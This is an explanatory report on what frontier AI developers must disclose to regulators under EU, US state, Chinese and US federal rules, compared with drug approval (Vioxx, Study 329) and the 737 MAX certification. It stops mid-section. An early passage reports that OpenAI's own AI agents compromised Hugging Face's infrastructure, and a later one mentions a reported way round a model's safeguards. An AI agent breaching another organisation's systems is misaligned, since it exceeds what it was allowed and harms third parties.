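# What AI Developers Disclose to Regulators, and the Precedents in Medicines, Aviation and Banking

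## What disclosure to a regulator is, and which AI laws require it

A few private companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call them frontier developers, though each law defines the term differently. These companies design the tests, keep the results and decide when a model is ready for customers, while governments mostly see what the companies choose to publish. Several jurisdictions now require frontier developers to tell regulators part of what they know. Drug makers, aircraft makers and banks have had such obligations for decades, with mixed results.

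Disclosure to a regulator means that a company gives information, often in confidence, to a public authority with legal power over its conduct. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what an AI developer could report. The list includes the data, computing power and training objectives of models still in training, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also includes near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and occasions when the company's safety procedures failed or staff did not follow them. The case for requiring disclosure starts from how little of this outsiders can otherwise see. They see least when a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

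In one recent case, the public learned of an AI developer's internal security concerns from a newspaper, after the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two months later, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before the hack and that the company had ignored them.

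Kolt and colleagues suggest that if a regulator learned earlier that a model had new cyber or biological capabilities, national security experts in government could propose further tests or new safeguards. A regulator that receives reports from every developer can also compare them and notice when a near miss at one company resembles a near miss at another. The information also helps in writing rules. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the broad class that includes today's frontier models. California's law relies heavily on disclosure for this purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy while companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management.

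These are hopes more than findings, because Kolt and colleagues were proposing a system rather than measuring one. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. The proposal also depends on the receiving authority having the security to keep secrets, the technical skill to understand what it reads, the legal power and resources to respond, and independence from the companies.

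### One finding, four audiences

Suppose that two months before releasing a model, a developer runs a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do, on a task relevant to biological weapons. The developer expects a middling score, but the model performs like an expert. The company could tell the public, an outside auditor, its investors or a regulator, and each would receive rather different information.

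Companies edit what they publish because anyone can read it and it can't be taken back. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the newest of the American state laws, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving help with a biological weapon. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, provided it explains the nature of the redactions as far as it safely can. Readers would probably learn that a model had worrying biological abilities, but little about how the company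 found out. A model kept for internal use would not require a transparency report, because the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

An outside auditor sees more but answers a narrower question. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year to judge whether they have complied with the Act's safety requirements. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and without taking notes. Our hypothetical developer might pass easily, because it tested the model, recorded the score and followed its own procedures, and a surprising score is not itself a breach. The audit checks the company's conduct against a standard, so it can leave a dangerous result unaddressed. The auditor's report then goes to the state in redacted form.

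Disclosure to investors depends on whether the news matters to the value of their shares. Under a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule described in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The rule does not cover evaluation scores, which are not cybersecurity incidents, or companies without publicly traded securities. The finding might appear later as a general warning in a share prospectus. Duball quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". Share buyers can learn something about legal risk from this warning, but it would not help a public health official.

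A regulator, by contrast, can receive the score, the method behind it and the company's doubts about both, and can then ask questions. Confidentiality makes this possible, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator did anything. Kolt and colleagues try to reduce this problem by splitting the information. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to government. Information about test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues concede that the split is untidy, since a technique for making a model behave well is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

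Under current American law, a regulator would learn of a high score on the biology test only indirectly. State laws require developers to report critical safety incidents promptly, but a high score is not by itself such an incident. Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. If the assessment covered the biology test, the state would learn of the score from that summary, possibly after the model's release. Merken and Scarcella reach a similar conclusion about public disclosure under American law generally. They write that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to reveal it unless it also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers a sector's own rules.

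### Four questions to ask of any duty

Duties to disclose differ so much in their details that it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. What triggers the duty?
2. What must the company say?
3. Who receives it, and with what powers?
4. What protects a company or employee who discloses, and what punishes one who conceals or misleads?

The incident rules of California and Illinois are useful to compare because the drafters in Illinois borrowed so much from California. California's provisions, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, give a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. Illinois gives it 72 hours from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Illinois deadline is much tighter than the difference in days suggests, because a company cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. Both states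 shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the company must then tell whichever authority fits the emergency, such as the police.

The developer has to disclose little. On the reporting forms in both states, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. It is not asked for logs, test data or an analysis of causes. If it learns more later, it may amend its report but doesn't have to.

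In California, incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency, the Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois, they go to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. The recipients must review the reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The incident provisions don't give them power to halt a model because of what a report contains. Whether they have the technical skill that Kolt and colleagues call for will depend on whom they hire, and they compete with AI developers for staff. Of the people credited in the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined the California office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

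Both laws have more developed protections than penalties. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and so are the summaries about internal use, which only officials with a specific need to know may read. In Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities. Neither state's incident provisions include leniency for a developer that promptly reports its own failure. The main civil penalties in Illinois apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the Act's penalty clause does not mention them.

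Older industries have developed four main forms of disclosure, which differ in what triggers them. A company provides evidence before release because it wants to sell something, as when a drug maker submits its trial results. It gives notice of design changes when it alters a product that the regulator has already examined or is still examining, a familiar problem in aircraft certification. It files incident reports after an event. Standing examination needs no triggering event, so bank examiners are entitled to inspect a bank simply because it is operating. Current AI laws contain parts of all four forms, but very unevenly.

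### The laws as they stand in December 2026

The three American state laws are closely similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, finds their thresholds materially identical. All three set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, and reserve the heavier duties for companies with large revenues. The European Union and China take different approaches.

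| Law | Who is covered | Threshold | Receiving authority | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market; more duties for models with "systemic risk" | Above 10²⁵ operations the Act presumes systemic risk; no revenue threshold | AI Office of the European Commission | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
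| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Above 10²⁶ operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
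| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| China's filing and security-assessment rules | Providers of public generative AI services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | No compute or revenue threshold | Cyberspace Administration of China | Algorithm filing 1 March 2022; generative AI measures 15 August 2023 | 100,000 yuan under the filing rules; other laws can add heavier penalties |

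The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of which dangers they test for and what they will do at each level of danger. Only Illinois also requires an audit. It also charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, which may affect the staffing problem.

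The state laws differ most in who receives the reports. California and Illinois send them to agencies that normally handle disasters. New York sends them to an office within the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, where staff are used to handling confidential files and dealing with companies reluctant to discuss them. This difference may matter more than the size of the fines, though the New York law has not yet taken effect.

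The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it or of knowing that it will. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and supply it to the AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to showing compliance, give the AI Office a Model Report on the risks and safeguards of each model with systemic risk. The AI Office can also demand further documents and test models itself. No American state's frontier AI law gives a regulator comparable powers.

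For a large developer, the maximum fine is also much higher in Europe than in Illinois. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in Europe. Illinois could fine the same company at most $3 million for a repeated violation, about 0.03% of a $10 billion turnover. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity would also hurt the company. But a large developer that weighed only the fine against the money lost by delaying a release would have little reason to report in Illinois.

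China's rules apply to services offered to the public, regardless of the size of the model behind them. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The 2023 measures exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover a powerful model used only internally. The American state laws, by contrast, require large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

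### The missing federal duty in the United States

The United States briefly had a national reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their training activities, on who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on the results of red-teaming. According to Kolt and colleagues, the order initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The three state laws kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

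Nothing general has replaced it. Merken and Scarcella, writing for Reuters in September 2026, found no single federal law aimed at the developers of highly capable AI and no incident-reporting system that generally obliges them to disclose dangerous behaviour when they discover it. Other federal laws apply only in particular areas, such as the investor rule and some statutes that require health and financial companies to report breaches of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, but this power does not oblige developers to disclose the dangers they find.

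The federal government has meanwhile asked for information without requiring it. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The arrangement gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At that point, outsiders could not check what companies were volunteering to show.

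Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it. In a White House statement on 3 December, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies committed to set up internal safety-monitoring teams and engage outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, observes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The dated commitments may well improve what the companies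 know about themselves, but none of them is a duty to give findings to a public authority.

Congress has considered many AI bills but has not passed a general disclosure duty. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. By 4 December there were three more ambitious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let them test models before internal use as well,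 though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and, like MONITOR, relies on independent verification organisations. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

In that comparison, Hashim and colleagues also write that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That seems to conflict with other sources, which describe the current review as voluntary. Both descriptions could be right, because a company that depends on government goodwill may treat a request as an order, and officials may have come to expect that. But such an arrangement depends on which administration is in office, and a developer that declined the review would not break any general federal reporting law.

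## Evidence before release: the approval of medicines

A drug maker, unlike an AI developer, cannot sell a new product in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and to win approval the company must give the agency almost everything it has learned about the drug. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, floated an FDA-style licensing scheme for AI models before the June 2026 executive order. The merits of such a scheme depend partly on what the FDA has achieved with its power to demand evidence, and the histories of two drugs, Vioxx and paroxetine, show where such powers fall short.

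### What a drug maker hands over

The FDA learns about a drug years before it goes on sale. Before testing the drug in people, the company files an application with its results from animals, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and it can stop the trial from starting if reviewers see an unreasonable risk to the volunteers.

Trials then usually run in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can see how the body handles it and what dose people tolerate. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients, whom researchers normally assign at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Before the phase 3 results come in, the company commits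 to a primary endpoint, the measure that will decide whether the trial succeeds, such as the number of deaths within a year. It often settles this in meetings with the FDA. The commitment matters because a trial measures dozens of things, and a few will look good by luck.

The application to sell the drug contains full reports of the trials, including those that failed. It also contains data on each patient, and the complete case records of patients who died during a trial or left it because of a side effect. A separate part describes the ingredients, the factory and the quality tests. The FDA keeps most of this information secret even after approval. The company proposes a label, which is the official description, for doctors, of the drug's uses and dangers.

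FDA statisticians then rerun the company's analyses from the patient data and run others of their own. They might change how they count patients who dropped out, or check whether the whole benefit comes from one hospital. Inspectors visit factories and some of the trial clinics, where they compare the original records with what the company submitted. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has traditionally relied on companies' own analyses, and did not start a pilot project to examine raw patient data until 2022.

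The standard review of a new compound takes ten months after an initial 60-day check. The regulator then approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong with the application. Approval covers particular uses and a particular label, although doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes. The company must keep reporting side effects after approval.

### How the burden of proof moved to the seller

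Americans could once sell a medicine without testing it. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and the mixture killed more than 100 people. Selling it broke no federal law, and officials could seize the stock only because the company called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

The law Congress passed in 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company could start selling 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer with doubts about the sedative thalidomide, repeatedly declared the application for it incomplete in 1960 and 1961, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide meanwhile caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

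In 1962 Congress ended the automatic approval of new drugs and required sellers to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. If the evidence is missing or inconclusive, the FDA must refuse approval, and it doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous or useless. This gives a company with weak evidence a reason to run another trial, whereas a law that only required companies to report what they knew would have given it a reason to stop investigating.

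### Vioxx: the regulator had the data

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding, and Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was gentler. Its VIGOR trial gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or Vioxx, with Vioxx given at twice the highest dose then recommended for long-term use. Each group had roughly 4,000 patients. Those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems but five times as many heart attacks, 20 against 4.

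Merck sent the trial to the FDA in June 2000 because it wanted the label to mention the benefit to the stomach. Its first analysis counted 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. In October it told the FDA about three more that had happened after its cut-off date. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November without those three, so for several months the FDA had a fuller count than doctors who read the journal. The agency made the full count public in February 2001, when its outside advisers met to discuss the trial. In 2005 the journal's editors issued a formal expression of concern about the omission of the three heart attacks.

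VIGOR had no placebo group, so the advisers could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation, but naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

The FDA and Merck then spent more than a year negotiating the wording of the label. The new version appeared in April 2002, 22 months after Merck had submitted the trial. It listed the heart attacks under "precautions", a less prominent place than the FDA had wanted, and included the benefit to the stomach. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, later told a Senate committee that the agency could not dictate a label's wording and had to negotiate it. The FDA could have started proceedings to withdraw the drug, but that would have been a drastic response to an ambiguous result.

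Merck voluntarily withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a new trial found about twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events in patients taking it as in those taking a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they applied risks from trials to prescription figures, but even a fraction of that number would be a disaster.

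In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order changes to a drug's label. When the agency learns of a new danger, it can notify the company, which has 30 days to propose a label change or argue against one. After further discussion, normally limited to 30 days, the FDA can order the change. The process should take about three months. The FDA had the full VIGOR count for nearly four years before Vioxx left the market, but its only options then were to persuade the company to act or to withdraw the drug.

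### Study 329: the law did not clearly ask

In the 1990s, a company that later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tested paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in Britain as Seroxat, on 275 adolescents with depression. The trial, Study 329, compared it with an older antidepressant and a placebo. Paroxetine did no better than the placebo on either of the primary endpoints set in advance. A 1998 company memo recommended managing the release of the data to limit the commercial damage. A 2001 journal article nevertheless presented the drug as effective for teenagers, based on other measures. When Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the patient data for the *BMJ* in 2015, they found no benefit, and more harm than the article had reported.

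In May 2003, GSK gave the British medicines regulator the results of its trials of paroxetine in children and teenagers. Some of the results were already years old. About two weeks later, the regulator advised doctors not to prescribe the drug to under-18s, because self-harm and potentially suicidal behaviour had been between 1.5 and 3.2 times as common on paroxetine as on placebo.

The regulator then opened a criminal investigation into whether GSK should have reported sooner. It took more than four years, covered about a million pages and ended in March 2008 without a prosecution. The law required companies to report safety information about a drug in its normal conditions of use. Paroxetine had no British licence for under-18s, so lawyers could argue that a trial in teenagers fell outside the duty, even though doctors were prescribing the drug to teenagers. The regulator's chief executive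 said that GSK could and should have reported earlier. Britain then tightened its rules, and EU law since 2010 has explicitly required companies to report results from all uses and patient groups, licensed or not.

The gap arose because a company assembles a dossier to get permission to sell a drug for a particular use, and GSK had no permission to sell paroxetine for teenagers in Britain. Similarly, duties tied to the release of an AI model do not cover models kept for internal use.

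### What the requirement costs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1973. He found that American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he projected forward the relationship between market size and the number of new drugs in the years up to 1962. The projection stayed close to 40 a year, so he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He also argued that doctors had mostly abandoned ineffective drugs without the government's help, so the law had few benefits to offset the loss of new drugs. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all their spending on medicines.

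Critics replied that the number of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s and was already falling when Congress acted. It also fell in Britain, which had no equivalent law at the time. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the two countries and found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen during the 1960s by a factor of about six in the United States and about three in Britain. On that evidence, something other than American law explains much of the decline, but the law may still have doubled the cost of developing a drug.

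FDA officials also objected to counting every new drug equally, and maintained that the number of important new medicines had held fairly steady. The belief that doctors had already weeded out useless drugs also looks weak. After 1962 the FDA reviewed whether the medicines it had approved since 1938 worked. By 1984 it had reviewed more than 3,400 products and judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. The law probably delayed or prevented some useful drugs, though fewer than Peltzman's figures suggest, and it removed many that didn't work.

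### The Model Report in Europe

The nearest AI equivalent to the drug dossier is the Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give to the AI Office. It must contain:

- a description of the model, including its design, its capabilities, how the developer trained it and how the developer intends it to behave;
- the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, with the safety margins it has allowed and the conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding;
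- the methods and results of its risk assessment, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- its safeguards, including its security against theft of the model;
- reports from independent outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

The second item has no exact counterpart in the United States. It is arguably the most useful because it requires developers to write down what would prove them wrong, which the AI Office can check later.

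The deadline is much looser than in medicine. A signatory must supply the report by the time it places the model on the EU market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it promptly sends an interim version that includes its reasons for releasing the model. So the AI Office may not receive the full report until customers have been using the model for three weeks. Signatories must update the report when something undermines their reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

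More than two dozen companies had signed the Code when the Commission published its first list in August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the Model Report. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

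### Early access in the United States

The American scheme works differently, because the government receives the model itself. Under the June order, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of how good models are at cyber operations to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. The public release may come later.

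Officials with access to a model can run tests that the developer never thought of, whereas drug companies run the trials that the FDA reviews. But the order includes no request for the developer's own test results, failed experiments or training records, and it covers only cyber capabilities. A developer whose model performed like an expert on a biological weapons task would have no reason to submit it unless the model was also good at hacking.

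The length of the review was contentious, for reasons similar to Peltzman's objections to drug regulation. The May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that President Trump withdrew an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness. The signed order also states that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

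Two episodes that summer made it harder to call disclosure voluntary. Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing a way round Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and government researchers had tested it. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could do everything the report described. It has since promised designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice when it finds significant misuse.

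In early June, OpenAI said it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 26 June it restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI first gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The think tank argues that the export controls on Anthropic threatened every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the political right, had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

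A formal licence would have been hard to defend in court. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that mandatory approval needs either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one. The administration instead used export law against a model that was already on sale. Like the FDA with Vioxx, officials had worrying information but no power designed for it. The FDA negotiated for more than a year, while the administration acted within three days of the release, and its export order led to both versions being switched off for every user worldwide.

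Much less is known about what has happened since August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met its 1 August deadline for finishing the testing framework but would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By September a coalition from left and right was calling for publication. The large companies had read the document, but open-source developers had largely missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer that took part could still share its model with a foreign government. A new AI developer cannot look up what the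 framework requires, as a drug company can with the FDA's requirements, and nobody outside can judge whether the reviews have found anything.

### The comparison, item by item

| | New drug in the United States | Model Report in the EU | Early access in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | For companies that sign the Code | No |
| When is it due? | Before human trials, and again before sale | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
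| What standard applies? | An endpoint fixed before the results, and a legal test of safety and effectiveness | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | A classified cyber threshold |
| What raw material does the authority get? | Data on every patient | At least five samples per relevant evaluation, and more on request | The model itself |
| Can the authority refuse release? | Yes | No, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | No |

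The difference in the last row matters most in practice. A drug company with thin evidence has to wait, while an AI developer with thin evidence can release its model on the planned day, in Europe as well as in the United States. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is substantial, but it has to build a case first, so the burden of proof falls on the regulator. A power to refuse release would also have drawbacks. The government held up GPT-5.6's broad launch for 12 days, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A ten-month review like those for drugs could outlast a model's time at the frontier. Anthropic had a successor to Fable 5, Fable 5.1, within months.

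Access to raw data is a smaller obstacle, because a developer could give a regulator complete test records on request. At present outsiders mostly rely on system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic itself judges which of its chemical and biological risk levels the model has reached. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because those results depended on internal testing systems. An FDA statistician who could not reproduce a company's main result would send the application back.

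Agreeing on an endpoint would be harder. Everyone accepts that fewer deaths is a good result for a heart drug, but no AI test score is as widely accepted. Anthropic wrote after the Fable episode that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a flaw in a model's safeguards. Developers may also train their models to do well on whatever test becomes important. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of developers, customers and regulators to see whether keeping test details secret would help. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real companies.

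The NSA's classified test may become the first official endpoint. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) argues that the order rejects an FDA for AI but builds the measuring tool such an agency would need. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. The FDA also sets and applies its own standards, but it publishes its guidance and often takes difficult cases to public meetings of its advisers, as it did with Vioxx.

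AI developers also have no equivalent of a drug trial's patients. Those patients stand in for the people who will later take the drug, and because researchers assign treatments at random, they can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce such a result. Most AI evaluations sample tasks instead of people, and nobody knows how well those tasks represent what millions of users will ask for. Researchers can create a control group by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without a model. But they can't recruit the few people who would build a weapon, and they can't let anyone finish one, so they measure something safer, such as whether beginners can complete an ordinary laboratory procedure.

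## When the company checks itself: aircraft certification and the duty of candour

The FDA employs statisticians to rerun a drug company's analyses. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has never had enough engineers to check an airliner that thoroughly, so it lets manufacturers' employees do most of the checking. The arrangement has a good record overall, but the FAA depends on companies to volunteer information it would not think to ask for, much as governments depend on AI developers. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had left parts of the FAA unaware of how a new piece of software worked.

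### How an airliner gets its certificate

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft, to explain how it will prove compliance by calculation, on a test rig or in flight. If a feature is so new that the ordinary rules don't fit it, FAA engineers write an "issue paper" on how to deal with it. Finally, someone must review the evidence for each rule and find that the design complies. A separate FAA office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots will need and reviews their manuals.

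A manufacturer that updates an old design can apply for an amended certificate, and the FAA then concentrates on what has changed. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied in January 2012 and received its certificate in March 2017.

The person who finds that a design complies often works for the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees draw a company salary but act on the FAA's behalf, and they are legally expected to put the FAA's interests first. The FAA used to appoint them individually. In 2009 it let Boeing choose and manage them under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*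 (2020).

The FAA delegates mainly because it is short of staff. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Expertise matters too, because an engineer who has spent years on a flight control system understands it better than a visiting official. Even a critical 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General began by noting the FAA's historically excellent safety record.

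### Candour is more than answering truthfully

A duty of candour is the obligation to tell a regulator what it would want to know, even when it has not asked. Suppose an inspector asks whether an engine part passed its strength test, and it passed on the fourth attempt. The manufacturer could truthfully answer "yes", but a candid one would also mention the three failures.

Some regulators write this duty into their rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to disclose anything of which it "would reasonably expect notice". Operators of American nuclear plants must report information with significant implications for public safety within two working days of identifying it, even if no other rule covers it.

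Such duties are vague, because a company can't always tell what an official would find important. If it fears punishment for guessing wrong, it may send so many documents that officials miss the important ones. American criminal law mostly avoids this problem. It punishes lies and misleading half-truths to federal officials, but courts generally treat silence as a crime only when some other rule required the company to speak.

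### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It fitted larger engines to the old airframe and had to mount them higher and further forward. This made the aircraft tend to pitch up further when its nose was already steeply raised. In one required test manoeuvre, the control column also slackened, although the rules called for smooth resistance.

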